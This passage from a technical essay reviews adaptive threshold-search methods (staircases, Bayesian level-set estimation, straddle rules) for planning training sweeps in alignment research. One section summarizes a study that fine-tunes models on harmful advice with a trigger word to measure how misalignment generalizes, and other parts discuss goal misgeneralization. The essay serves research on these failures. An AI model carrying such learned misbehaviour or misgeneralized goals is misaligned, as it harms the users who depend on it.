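2. Work out what the distribution would become after a failure, and what it would become after a pass.
3. Calculate the entropy of both distributions and average them, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes.
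4. Train at the level with the lowest average.

Psi sometimes tests away from the threshold because runs on the shoulders of the curve give more information about s. A researcher who wants only the threshold can use a variant called psi-marginal, which sums the probabilities over s before calculating the entropy.

*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) simulated these methods with 60 to 120 trials and compared them with a fixed design of nine logarithmically spaced levels. On curves that only rise, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as the fixed design at 120 trials, and with 60 trials it did about as well as Psi did with 120. The levels spanned a factor of 3,000, so most of the fixed trials were far from any given threshold, and Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that a typical experiment would concentrate its levels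 more. A test with 60 trials is quick in their field, but it would be a big experiment if each trial meant fine-tuning a large model.

Clinical trials are closer to that scale. In a phase I trial, investigators look for the dose at which a target share of patients, often between 20 and 33%, suffer serious side effects. In the *continual reassessment method*, they refit a curve of risk against dose after every small group of patients. As *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* explains, the next group receives the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, or the highest dose whose estimated risk is below it.

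The leukaemia trial *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* had five candidate doses and a target risk of 33%. Before it began, the investigators guessed the doses' risks at 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50%. They gave the first three patients the lowest dose, updated all five estimates with Bayes' theorem, and used them to choose the dose for the next three.

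This method is useful for sweeps mainly because it can target any failure rate. It starts at the lowest dose to protect patients, but a sweep doesn't need this precaution because a failed training run normally harms nobody.

Oron shows that the continual reassessment method doesn't always converge on the right dose, and that a few unusual patients can skew a small trial, so two trials under identical conditions may behave very differently. He also argues that the simulations that made the method popular didn't compare it fairly with staircases. His own hybrid follows a staircase unless the fitted curve gives strong enough evidence to override it. In his simulations, the hybrid was more robust than continual reassessment and moderately more accurate than either method alone. It seems a sensible default when a researcher can do only 20 or 30 runs and has no earlier sweep to suggest the shape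 of the curve.

### How much an adaptive search can gain

Castro and Nowak worked out the best possible performance of adaptive and fixed designs, which they call active and passive learning. They describe the response near the threshold by

|p(x) − 1/2| ≈ c|x − θ|^(κ − 1)

The exponent κ measures how gradually the failure rate crosses 50%. If κ is 1, the rate jumps, for example from 20% to 80%. If κ is 2, it crosses with a non-zero slope, as a logistic curve does. If κ is greater than 2, the curve is flat at the crossing.

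Their measure of error is *excess risk*. Suppose someone uses the estimated threshold to predict whether a run at a random point will fail. The excess risk is how much more often this prediction is wrong than one based on the true threshold. For n runs and κ above 1, the best possible rates are

adaptive: n^(−κ/(2κ − 2))
fixed: n^(−κ/(2κ − 1))

With a jump, the excess risk of an adaptive search falls exponentially, while that of a fixed design falls as 1/n. With a linear crossing, the excess risk falls as n^(−1) for an adaptive search and n^(−2/3) for a fixed design. As κ grows, both rates approach n^(−1/2) and the adaptive search loses its advantage.

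In a sweep, the error in the threshold's location matters more than the excess risk. Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, convert the adaptive rate from excess risk to location error and get n^(−1/(2κ − 2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The same conversion gives n^(−1/(2κ − 1)) for fixed designs.

| Crossing | Error in location, fixed design | Error in location, adaptive search | Runs for ten times the precision |
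|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (κ = 1) | 1/n | Exponential | 10 times as many, or a constant number more |
| Linear (κ = 2) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) | 1,000 times as many, or 100 times |

Castro and Nowak expect the linear case to be the most common in practice. It also seems the most natural case for training runs, because differences between seeds tend to smooth the response curve.

These rates hold for large n and require no assumptions about the curve away from the threshold. With a logistic curve, the error of a fixed design also shrinks as n^(−1/2), so the adaptive search is better only by a constant factor. If s is known, the best possible standard error is 2s/√n when every run is exactly at the threshold, and about √(sR/n) when runs are spread evenly over a range R much wider than s. The evenly spread design therefore needs about R/(4s) times as many runs for the same precision.

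In the invented example, R is 100 and s is 5, so that ratio is 5. With 40 runs, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for an even grid and 1.6 for runs exactly at the threshold. A staircase with 5-point steps is a very simple rule, but once it had settled it would achieve about 1.8, which is most of the possible gain. The ratio would be 25 if s were 1 and less than 2 if s were 15. In the latter case, a grid would be better for many purposes because all its runs can train at once.

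### More than one crossing

All these methods rely on the response curve crossing the chosen level exactly once. When a run fails, the researcher infers which side of the threshold it is on, and that inference is wrong if the curve turns back. The curve did turn back in the mazes with keys and chests, and in some of Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code mixtures.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues found another in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026). They tried to stop a language model from generalizing bad behaviour. During *midtraining*, a stage between general training and fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with this word in its instructions, and tested it without the word.

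O'Brien and colleagues did this with nine 120-billion-parameter models, using between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of the documents. The smallest amount had little effect. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 26% on questions similar to the fine-tuning data and 19% on other tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, it rose again to 38% and 26%. They suggest that with enough documents, the examples of misbehaviour may become more salient to the model than the condition attached to them, but they didn't test this.

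Suppose success means at most 30% misalignment on the first measure. A researcher who tests only the two ends of the range sees two failures and may conclude that no amount of data works. A staircase that adds documents after every failure works well if it starts at 10 million tokens, but if it starts at 1.8 billion, it keeps moving away from the amounts that succeed.

The evidence is weaker for the upturn than for the initial fall. Each result is an average over five fine-tuning data sets, but each amount had only one midtrained model, so the error bars leave out variation between midtraining runs. Some of the rise could be chance. A researcher planning a search still can't assume that more of a helpful ingredient always helps.

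In simulations by Chopin and colleagues, every method that assumed a rising curve failed when the simulated curve rose and then fell, with a median bias above 4,000%. The fixed design also failed, because its fitted curve couldn't decrease. Adding a parameter for the decline brought the median bias of all the methods below 5%. For the best two methods, including psi-marginal, the extra parameter didn't worsen the estimates on rising curves at 120 trials and worsened them only a little at 60.

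For a sweep with fewer runs, a coarse grid is a more practical safeguard. Five to nine values across the whole range will reveal a second crossing unless both crossings fall between the same two neighbouring values. Each change between passing and failing then needs its own search, by bisection or a staircase, between the two grid values on either side of it.

### Several runs per round

An adaptive search needs the result of one run before it can choose the next. If a run takes a day, bisection takes six days to do what a grid does in one with enough machines. Testing several points per round is a compromise. With k evenly spaced points inside the bracket, each round divides it into k + 1 parts and keeps one of them, so r rounds shrink the bracket by a factor of (k + 1)^r. Without noise, and with the outcomes at both ends known, these are the options for narrowing the range by a factor of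 at least 40:

| Points per round | Rounds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 39 | 1 | 39 |

Adding a second round saves 27 runs and takes one extra day. Going from two rounds to six saves only six more runs.

The same idea works for probabilistic bisection when runs are noisy. The researcher tests the three quartiles of the current distribution at once, multiplies the probability of each candidate threshold by q for every run that points towards it and by 1 − q for every run that points away, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the distribution starts uniform, q is 0.8, and the three results place the threshold between the second and third tested points. The four quarters of the range then have probabilities of 4, 16, 64 and 16%. If the results are inconsistent, as when the middle one differs from both its neighbours, the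 distribution stays wide.

Ramdas and Singh's method also works in rounds and doesn't require a value for q. Each round spreads an equal batch of runs evenly over the current search interval and estimates the threshold from that batch, for example by finding the split that disagrees with the fewest runs. The next round covers an interval half as wide, centred on the estimate. The method uses at most about half of log₂ n rounds, so 64 runs would be divided into three batches of about 21. Halving narrows the interval slowly compared with the table above, but it leaves room for errors in the estimate. The method comes close to the best possible rate whether the crossing is sharp or gradual.

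Staircases can use batches too. In the group version that Oron describes, k runs train simultaneously at the same level, and the next batch moves up if none of them fails and down if any does. This targets the same failure rate as a staircase that moves up after k passes in a row, so batches of three settle around a failure rate of 21%. To target 50% with batches of three, the researcher can move down if two or more runs fail and up otherwise.

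Runs may also differ in how much compute they need. Someone looking for the smallest sufficient amount of midtraining data can save the model at the largest amount found to be insufficient and continue training from there, so a test takes more training the further it lies into the bracket. Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, solved the same problem for moving sensors that search for the edge of a smoke plume. They minimize the expected length of the final bracket plus λ times the distance travelled. The best final step goes a fraction 1/2 − λ/4 of the way into the bracket, and the best earlier steps go less far. With λ at 1, the last test is a quarter of the way in. Cutting the bracket in half is best only when λ is 0, so that distance carries no penalty.

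## Bayesian searches across several hyperparameters

When the threshold for harmful data shifts with the learning rate, it is a curve across the two settings, and a third setting makes it a surface. Bryan and colleagues point out that a bracket then no longer isolates a single point, because infinitely many crossing points lie between a region that passes and one that fails.

A researcher could still bisect the share of harmful data separately at each learning rate. With a third hyperparameter, testing five values of it at each of five learning rates would take 25 bisections, or 150 runs at six runs per bisection. Many of these runs are redundant, because the threshold at one learning rate is usually close to the threshold at a slightly higher one. Bayesian searches use that similarity by fitting a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untested configurations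 from the runs so far. An *acquisition rule* then scores each candidate configuration by how useful it would be to run.

### Why Bayesian optimization samples the wrong region

Bayesian optimization is the best-known search of this kind, and most tuning software includes it. It scores each candidate by how good its result could plausibly be, runs the one with the highest score, refits the surrogate model and repeats. Like other tuning methods, it soon concentrates its runs near the best value and leaves most of the boundary untested.

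*Level-set estimation* instead sorts configurations by whether a function is above or below a fixed value c. *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, treats optimization and level-set estimation in one framework. Optimization reduces uncertainty among configurations that might still be the best, while level-set estimation reduces it among those not yet classified as above or below c.

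Level-set estimation also needs wider coverage than optimization. Optimization often targets a single point, as Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) note in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, but the boundary between passing and failing can be a surface that stretches across the whole search space.

### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. For every configuration x, tested or not, it gives a mean μ(x), which is its best guess at the outcome, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is its uncertainty about that guess. It assumes that similar configurations have similar outcomes, and a *kernel* sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A common kernel is

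k = v exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))

where r is the distance between two configurations, v is the variance before any runs, and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which outcomes stay similar.

Suppose a researcher measures the share of bad answers and initially expects about 30% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The first run gives 50%, and runs of the same configuration typically differ by 10 points. With m for the initial guess, y for the result and n for the noise variance, the prediction at any other configuration is

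μ(x) = m + (y − m) k/(v + n)
σ²(x) = v − k²/(v + n)

Here m is 30, y is 50, v is 400 and n is 100.

| Distance from the tested configuration | Predicted share of bad answers | Uncertainty (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 9 points |
| One length scale | 40% | 17 points |
| Two length scales | 32% | 20 points |

Even at the tested configuration, the prediction is 46% rather than 50%, because the result was partly noise. Two length scales away, the run has almost no effect on the prediction. With more runs, the formulas use matrices, but each prediction is still the initial guess plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and that guess.

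The software usually estimates the length scales from the runs, often one for each setting. A very long length scale means that the setting hardly matters. Distances depend on the scale of each axis, so a learning rate that spans several factors of ten should enter as a logarithm.

### The straddle rule

Bryan and colleagues proposed the *straddle* rule for choosing the next run. In its general form, the score of a candidate is

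a(x) = √β·σ(x) − |μ(x) − c|

The first term rewards uncertainty and the second penalizes distance from the crossing level c. Bryan and colleagues set √β to 1.96, so a negative score means the 95% interval around the prediction doesn't include c.

The table applies the rule to three invented candidates with c at 50%. A is close to the boundary, in a region that already has many runs. B is farther from the boundary, in a poorly explored region. C is very uncertain but probably safe.

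| Candidate | μ | σ | Straddle score | Chance that μ is on the wrong side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 3 | 3.9 | 25% |
| B | 35% | 15 | 14.4 | 16% |
| C | 5% | 18 | −9.7 | 0.6% |

The next run goes to B. Simpler rules would choose differently. Testing wherever the model is most likely to be on the wrong side leads to A, and testing wherever it is most uncertain leads to C. Bayesian optimization for a low failure rate would also go to C, because its interval extends furthest down. (It extends to −30%, since an ordinary Gaussian process has no way of knowing that a rate can't be negative. Modelling the log odds avoids this.)

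Bryan and colleagues compared these rules on a wavy function of two variables and counted how many evaluations each needed to classify 99% of test points correctly. Straddle needed 106, testing the most uncertain point needed 207, and random draws needed 617. Testing the point most likely to be misclassified did not reach 99% in 10,000 evaluations, because once that rule finds a point on the boundary, it keeps testing nearby. With four variables and a target of 95%, straddle needed 1,265 evaluations and random draws 6,254. Even 106 fine-tuning runs of a large language model would be a big experiment, but the test functions were deliberately difficult, with boundaries in several pieces, so a smoother boundary might need far fewer.

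If √β were 1, candidate A would score 1 and B would score 0, so the search would keep sampling the part of the boundary it had already located. If √β were very large, the search would spread its runs almost evenly, regardless of where the boundary was. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, avoid choosing a fixed β by drawing a new one for every run from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives √β an average of about 1.25. B would then have the highest score in 56% of draws and A in 24%. In the remaining 20%, all three scores would be negative, and the candidates would tie because the rule replaces negative scores with zero.

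The randomized straddle rule, unlike the original, has a proof that it finds the boundary. Inatsu and colleagues prove that its expected error shrinks towards zero, where the error weights each misclassified configuration by how far its true value is from c. In their experiments, it performed as well as existing methods or better.

Another family of rules divides uncertainty by distance instead of subtracting one from the other. In *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) score a candidate by

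a(x) = σ(x)/max(ε, |μ(x) − c|)

The small constant ε keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the prediction is almost exactly c. Its size can also change where the next run goes. With ε at 1 point, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1, so the next run goes to A. With ε at 5 points, A drops to 0.6 and B scores higher, so the next run goes to B.

### Deciding when to stop

Someone running a sweep also needs to know when a configuration is settled. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) introduced a rule that sorts candidates as the search proceeds:

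1. After each run, compute the interval μ(x) ± √β·σ(x) for every unclassified candidate, and keep only the part that overlaps with all its earlier intervals.
2. If the interval lies above c, apart from a tolerance ε, classify the candidate as above.
3. If it lies below c with the same tolerance, classify it as below.
4. Run the unclassified candidate whose interval extends furthest on both sides of c, measured by the shorter of the two sides.
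5. Stop when no unclassified candidates remain.

With √β at 1.96 and ε at 5 points, C is classified as below 50% because its interval ends at 40%. A is also classified as below, because its interval runs from 42% to 54% and the 4 points above 50% are within the tolerance ε. B's interval runs from 6% to 64%, so it stays unclassified and gets the next run. If the rule used only the latest interval instead of its overlap with earlier ones, step 4 would be identical to straddle.

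Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the search ends with each candidate classified correctly for some level within ε of c. The proof assumes that the true function is a draw from the Gaussian process, and it requires a β much larger than 1.96². For 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, √β has to be about 6.3 by the hundredth run. Intervals that wide make the search slow to classify any candidate.

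The tolerance is measured in failure rate, but a developer usually cares about the error in the control variable, x. At the threshold of a logistic curve with scale s, the failure rate changes by 1/(4s) per unit of x. If s is 5 percentage points of harmful data, a tolerance of 5 points in the failure rate allows an error of about 1 point in the threshold. If s is 15, the same tolerance allows an error of about 3 points.

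*An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui et al., 2025) adds a rule for ending the search early. It allows a third verdict, "too close to call", for configurations whose true value is within ε/2 of c. For each candidate, the surrogate gives the probabilities that the value is above c, below c, and more than ε/2 away from c. The smallest of the three measures how uncertain the candidate's verdict is. The search stops when the sum of these smallest probabilities over all candidates is low enough, for example 0.05 for 95% confidence that every verdict is correct.

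With a band from 45% to 55%, A contributes 0.17, B 0.16 and C 0.01. The sum is about 0.33, so the theorem guarantees only a 67% chance that all three verdicts are right, and the search continues. The guarantee depends on how accurate the surrogate is, since all the probabilities come from it. A 95% guarantee also becomes harder to reach as the list of candidates grows, even if the new candidates are nearly identical to the old ones. A researcher with a few hundred candidates might run out of compute long before reaching it.

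### Runs that only pass or fail

The methods so far assume that each run gives a graded score. Sometimes a run has only two outcomes, as when an agent either learns the intended goal or doesn't. The surrogate must then predict a probability. Letham and colleagues model it as

p(x) = Φ(f(x))

where f is a Gaussian process and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped function much like the logistic one. A failure probability of 50% corresponds to f = 0, and one of 10% to f = −1.28.

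A pass-or-fail result carries little information near the boundary, because its standard deviation at a 50% failure rate is 50 points. In the earlier example, a graded run reduced the uncertainty at the tested configuration from 20 points to 9. With the same formulas, a pass-or-fail run would reduce it only to about 19. Graded scores are therefore worth keeping when they exist, although the average share of bad answers and the probability that a run fails are different quantities and can cross 50% at different settings.

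Letham and colleagues worked out how to apply *look-ahead* rules to such data. For each candidate, a look-ahead rule does the following:

1. Suppose that a run there fails, and calculate how the surrogate would change.
2. Do the same for a pass.
3. Average the two results, weighted by the current probabilities of failing and passing.
4. Choose the candidate with the largest expected improvement.

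A *local* rule counts only the improvement at the candidate, while a *global* rule adds it up over the whole search space. On a test problem with two variables, straddle and one local rule were among the best methods, and every level-set rule clearly beat a scrambled Sobol sequence. With eight variables, straddle and the local rules did worse than the Sobol sequence. Two global rules did well throughout. One minimizes the remaining uncertainty about which side of the boundary each point is on, and the other picks the run expected to most change the estimated size of the failing region.

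The poor results came from sampling too often at the edges of the search space. A point on an edge has neighbours on only one side, so the surrogate is more uncertain there, and rules that sample where uncertainty is high keep returning to it. On a problem with six variables, one local rule placed 99% of its runs near an edge, compared with 47% for the Sobol sequence. Edges also take up more of the space as settings are added. The outer 5% at each end of each range makes up 19% of the space with two settings and 57% with eight. With graded scores, repeated runs on an edge soon reduce the uncertainty and the search moves on, but yes-or-no results are so noisy that the search can get stuck there.

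Letham and colleagues found the same pattern in a vision test with eight variables, using responses simulated from a model of one person's eyesight. They conclude that every study of these methods should include random or evenly spread points for comparison, which were missing from much of the earlier literature. Straddle seems a reasonable choice for a sweep over two or three settings. With six or more, a researcher who can't use a global rule is probably better off with a Sobol sequence.

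### Evidence from physics

Physicists have tested these searches on phase diagrams, which show what state a material is in under different conditions. Mapping a phase diagram closely resembles finding the failing region of a hyperparameter space, since each simulation is slow and only the boundaries matter.

Dai, Bruss and Glotzer (2018), in *Efficient Phase Diagram Sampling by Active Learning*, mapped the boundary between a pure liquid or gas and a mixture of the two in a standard model of a simple fluid. They labelled the two sides of the boundary −1 and 1, fitted a Gaussian process to the labels, and used a ratio rule much like that of Ngo and colleagues. Starting from five random points, the search needed 80% fewer samples than a uniform grid for roughly the same precision.

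Part of that saving may come from how the boundary was drawn rather than where the samples were placed. Dai and colleagues used the Gaussian process to draw a smooth boundary through their own samples, but for the grid they gave each untested point the phase of its nearest tested neighbour, which produces a jagged boundary. Fitting a Gaussian process to the grid's results as well would have separated the two effects.

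They also tested a version that chooses five points at a time, which is useful because researchers usually have several machines for training runs. It chooses the best point, lowers the scores of the surrounding points, chooses the best of what remains, and repeats. The batches also beat the grid by a wide margin. Researchers can also build a batch by updating the uncertainty σ(x) after choosing each point, without waiting for the runs to finish. This works because σ(x) in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel depends on where the runs are and not on their results.

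*Active Learning for Discovering Complex Phase Diagrams with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that handles any number of phases. Its acquisition rule redraws the phase diagram for each possible outcome of a candidate run and measures what fraction of the diagram changes. The next run goes where the expected change is greatest, which makes this a global rule in Letham's sense.

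They applied it to simulations of a magnetic material with three phases. On a grid of 441 points, the error fell below 5% after 37 simulations and reached zero after 141. With a third variable and 1,210 points, it fell below 5% after about 99. Both 37 and 99 are about 8% of the grid, but a similar number of simulations would be a much smaller share of a finer grid, so the absolute numbers are a better guide for planning a sweep. A sweep of 37 runs is feasible for small models. A training sweep would need more runs if its outcomes varied between seeds.

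One comparison method fitted a *support vector machine*, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points, and sampled only along that boundary. In an artificial diagram with four phases, the first two samples revealed two of them. Many of the classifier's samples then repeated earlier ones, and it never searched one region for undiscovered phases. The method of Zhu and colleagues had the whole diagram right after 83 steps. Dai and Glotzer's earlier method could handle only two phases and could not use known measurement error. On a noisy two-phase problem, the error after 50 samples was 3.3% for Dai and Glotzer's method, 1.8% for Zhu and colleagues' method, and 5.2% for the classifier.

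### Jumps

A Gaussian process assumes that the outcome changes smoothly, so it predicts a gradual change where the outcome actually jumps. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, measured how much this matters. In one of their simulations, a disc rolls between two walls across a landscape with two hollows and comes to rest in one of the hollows. The three settings are the launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls, and changing them can make the final position jump from one hollow to the other.

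Betti and colleagues scored each method by F1, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 when every point is classified correctly. Straddle did well with few simulations but then fell behind, and it never reached an F1 of 0.97 with up to 250 simulations. In a genetic switch model with four settings, neither straddle nor a rule that tests the most uncertain point reached 0.95 in any repetition. Support vector machines, trained only on which side of the boundary each run fell, did better in both cases. The best version moved along the estimated boundary and chose well-separated points on it, which avoided the repetitive sampling that Zhu and colleagues saw.

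If the share of bad answers jumps from 10% to 90%, no configuration gives 50%, so the 50% level set is empty even though there is still an obvious boundary. A classifier can locate that boundary without a configuration at exactly 50% and without reproducing the height of the jump.

The simulations were deterministic, and Betti and colleagues leave noisy outcomes to future work, so their results don't carry over directly to training runs. If the position of the jump varies from seed to seed, the failure rate across seeds is a smooth curve, and a Gaussian process may fit it well. The problem is more serious when the jump comes at almost the same place with every seed. Plotting the scores of the first 20 or 30 runs is a simple check. If nearly all are close to 0% or 100%, they can be converted to passes and failures and modeled with either a classifier or Letham's surrogate.

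An adaptive search can beat random draws even when the function has jumps. To classify 99% of points correctly on a discontinuous function of two variables, Bryan and colleagues needed 963 evaluations with straddle and 7,727 with random draws. However, straddle needed about nine times as many evaluations as it did on the smooth function.

### Isolated regions and fractal boundaries

A search can trace one boundary accurately and never find another. Suppose failures also occur in a separate pocket that covers a fifth of the range of each of three settings. The pocket takes up only 0.8% of the space, so 30 random starting runs have a 79% chance of missing it. The surrogate gives candidate C a 0.6% chance of failing because C's neighbours pass, and straddle won't select C while other candidates have higher scores. If C is in the pocket, that estimate is badly wrong, and the search is unlikely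 to test C and correct it.

None of the methods fully solves this problem. Zhu and colleagues designed theirs for materials in which isolated islands are unlikely. Dai and colleagues allow separate regions but require starting points in both phases. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their search refines boundaries it has already found and has no clear way to find others. A practical precaution is to begin with an evenly spread design and reserve perhaps a fifth of each later batch for further Sobol points, regardless of the acquisition rule. The search is then unlikely to miss a large pocket but may still miss a small one.

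Some boundaries are not smooth. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Sohl-Dickstein trained small networks on fine grids of hyperparameters, such as separate learning rates for two layers, and mapped where training converged and where it diverged. The border was fractal over more than ten orders of magnitude, with new detail at each magnification. When grid cells are made half as wide, a smooth curve in the plane passes through twice as many of them, while a fractal curve of dimension 1.5 passes through about 2.8 times as many, so each gain in resolution takes more runs than the last.

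That result concerns whether training works at all, and the boundaries of alignment failures may look different. If an alignment failure did have a boundary like that, the sensible goal would be to find the band of configurations where outcomes are unpredictable and stay on the safe side of it. Averaging over seeds might also blur the finest detail into a gradual transition, since each seed could have a slightly different boundary.

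### Use in alignment research

Alignment researchers don't seem to have adopted these methods. The sweeps by Wang, Abdel Sadek, Dubiński, O'Brien and their colleagues mostly tested a short list of values along one axis, and possibly no published alignment study has used level-set estimation to choose its training runs. This matters little for a single axis, because a staircase or a two-round grid is simpler and does nearly as well. It matters more for questions such as how the tolerable share of harmful data depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

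Existing software removes much of the work. For example, Secondmind Labs' *Active learning of feasibility regions* walks through finding a failing region with a Gaussian process. Ngo and colleagues suggest a related use in machine learning, which is to find the conditions, such as image brightness or camera angle, under which a finished model stays accurate enough. Each evaluation in that search only tests a model, so it takes far less compute than a training run.

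The maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would be a good place to try the method on training runs. In Cheese on a Dish, the agents' behaviour depended on both the share of distinguishing levels and the number of times the dish's position appeared in the input. Straddle should handle a search over these two settings well. Twenty Sobol runs followed by four batches of ten would take roughly 80 hours on a single graphics processor, based on the average time per run in the original sweep. Comparing the results with another 60 runs placed entirely by a Sobol sequence would show whether the adaptive search helped.

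## How differences between seeds blur or split a threshold

The response curve is an average over seeds, so it can hide what individual runs do. If the share of bad answers rises gradually from 0 to 100% as the share of harmful data grows, every model may be getting gradually worse, or each may flip abruptly from good to bad at a point that depends on its seed. Staircases and Gaussian processes can locate the average threshold in both cases, but a developer who plans to train only one model faces quite different risks in each.

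### Two explanations of one curve

Suppose the invented curve, with θ at 40% harmful data and s at 5, describes the average share of bad answers across seeds. In the sharp case, each seed has its own *per-seed threshold*, and the model gives no bad answers below it and only bad answers above it. These thresholds are scattered around 40%, and the average curve shows what fraction of them lie below each value of x. In the gradual case, every seed's model follows the average curve.

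| Harmful data | Average share of bad answers | Sharp case | Gradual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 12% of runs at 100%, the rest at 0% | Every run at 12% |
| 40% | 50% | Half the runs at 100%, half at 0% | Every run at 50% |
| 50% | 88% | 88% of runs at 100%, the rest at 0% | Every run at 88% |

In the sharp case, a developer who trains on data that is 30% harmful has a 12% chance of getting a thoroughly bad model. Testing would expose it at once, and retraining with a new seed would probably fix it. In the gradual case, the same data always produces a model with 12% bad answers, and a new seed won't help.

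The scores of individual runs can distinguish the two cases, but the averages can't. At 40% harmful data, the standard deviation between runs is 50 percentage points in the sharp case and close to zero in the gradual one. Runs at the far ends of the range don't help, because at each end they all score the same in both cases.

The researcher can also check without extra runs by plotting the average share of bad answers alongside the share of runs in which more than half the answers are bad. The two curves are identical in the sharp case. In the gradual case, the share of failing runs jumps from 0 to 100% at 40% harmful data, while the average share of bad answers rises slowly.

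A third possibility is that a seed has no lasting threshold, and each run is a fresh coin flip whose odds depend on x. At any one value of x, this looks just like the sharp case. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to run the same seeds at two nearby values, such as 38% and 42%. A seed with a lasting threshold cannot fail at 38% and pass at 42%, but with coin flips about 16% of seeds would do so, and the chance of seeing no such reversal among 20 seeds would be only 3%.

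The test works only if runs with the same seed are comparable at both values. Zhao, Qin and colleagues point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that one seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so a per-seed threshold in model size makes little sense. In a sweep over data mixtures, the initial weights can stay the same, but the data change. One way to keep that change small is to fix the order of the examples and replace good examples with bad ones in place, so that the 42% set contains every bad example from the 38% set.

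### The same problem in physics and psychology

Physicists know the sharp case from materials with random disorder. *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems* gives each sample of such a material its own "pseudocritical" temperature, which marks its transition. At any fixed temperature near the transition, some samples are well above their pseudocritical temperature and others well below it, so measurements vary greatly between samples. Measuring each sample at its own transition gives a much smaller error. The equivalent in a sweep would be to find each seed's threshold by bisection, then compare models at equal distances from their own thresholds. That takes several runs per seed and helps only if per-seed thresholds exist.

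In psychology, averaging learning curves can hide sudden changes in individuals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* repeats Estes's early warning that a mean curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group seems to learn it gradually. According to *Slow or sudden*, averaging across animals has also hidden how quickly many of them go from naive to expert.

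The same thing happens when researchers average training curves over seeds. They can avoid it by shifting each run's curve so that the onsets line up before averaging. But if they define the onset as the first checkpoint above some cutoff, they will often pick a checkpoint that scored high by luck, and the aligned average will then show a jump even where the real change is gradual. Scoring that checkpoint again on new prompts removes most of this effect.

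### Runs that split into two groups

When outcomes are *bimodal*, meaning that they form two separate groups, the mean may not be close to any single run's result. Zhao and colleagues found this in a sweep over data mixtures. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and output layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times per mixture, with different random weights each time.

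With 5% exam questions, most models scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. A researcher with one run at each value would have seen a sudden jump, but its position would have depended on the seed.

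These runs measured an ability. A second experiment is closer to goal misgeneralization, because two rules fit its training examples equally well. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The control variable was the share of other training sentences whose structure favours the correct rule. At 10%, some seeds scored 0% and the rest scored 80 to 100% on test sentences where the two rules give different answers. Even at 100%, some seeds learned the wrong rule. The response curve therefore levels off short of complete success, and no mixture in the range would let a developer count on every run learning the correct rule.

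Both the sharp and the gradual case occurred in this one task. With 90% favourable sentences, three-layer models all scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. So a researcher who finds gradual behaviour in a small model can't assume a larger one will behave the same way.

The two groups still appear when error is measured continuously, so a strict metric can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. For the 10% exam mixture, the chance of such a split arising from a single-peaked distribution was below 0.1%. But the models' ordinary training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a researcher watching only the loss would have missed the split.

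Bimodality also gives "the threshold" two possible meanings. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models of increasing size to add numbers longer than those in the training data, with 200 seeds per size. The first successes appeared abruptly, once models had three layers (or, in models of fixed depth, two attention heads per layer). The most common score jumped only at a larger size, and the share of successful runs rose gradually between the two sizes. If the outcome were a dangerous behaviour, it would become possible at the smaller size and typical at the larger one. A sweep with one or two seeds per size will usually find only the larger size.

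### Twin studies

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues first described the population of models they built to study such splits in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024). "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning inputs unlike those in training. The work compares models that share some influences and differ in others, as twin studies in genetics do with people.

The task was to classify strings of parentheses. In training, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. The test strings had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested, as in "))((".

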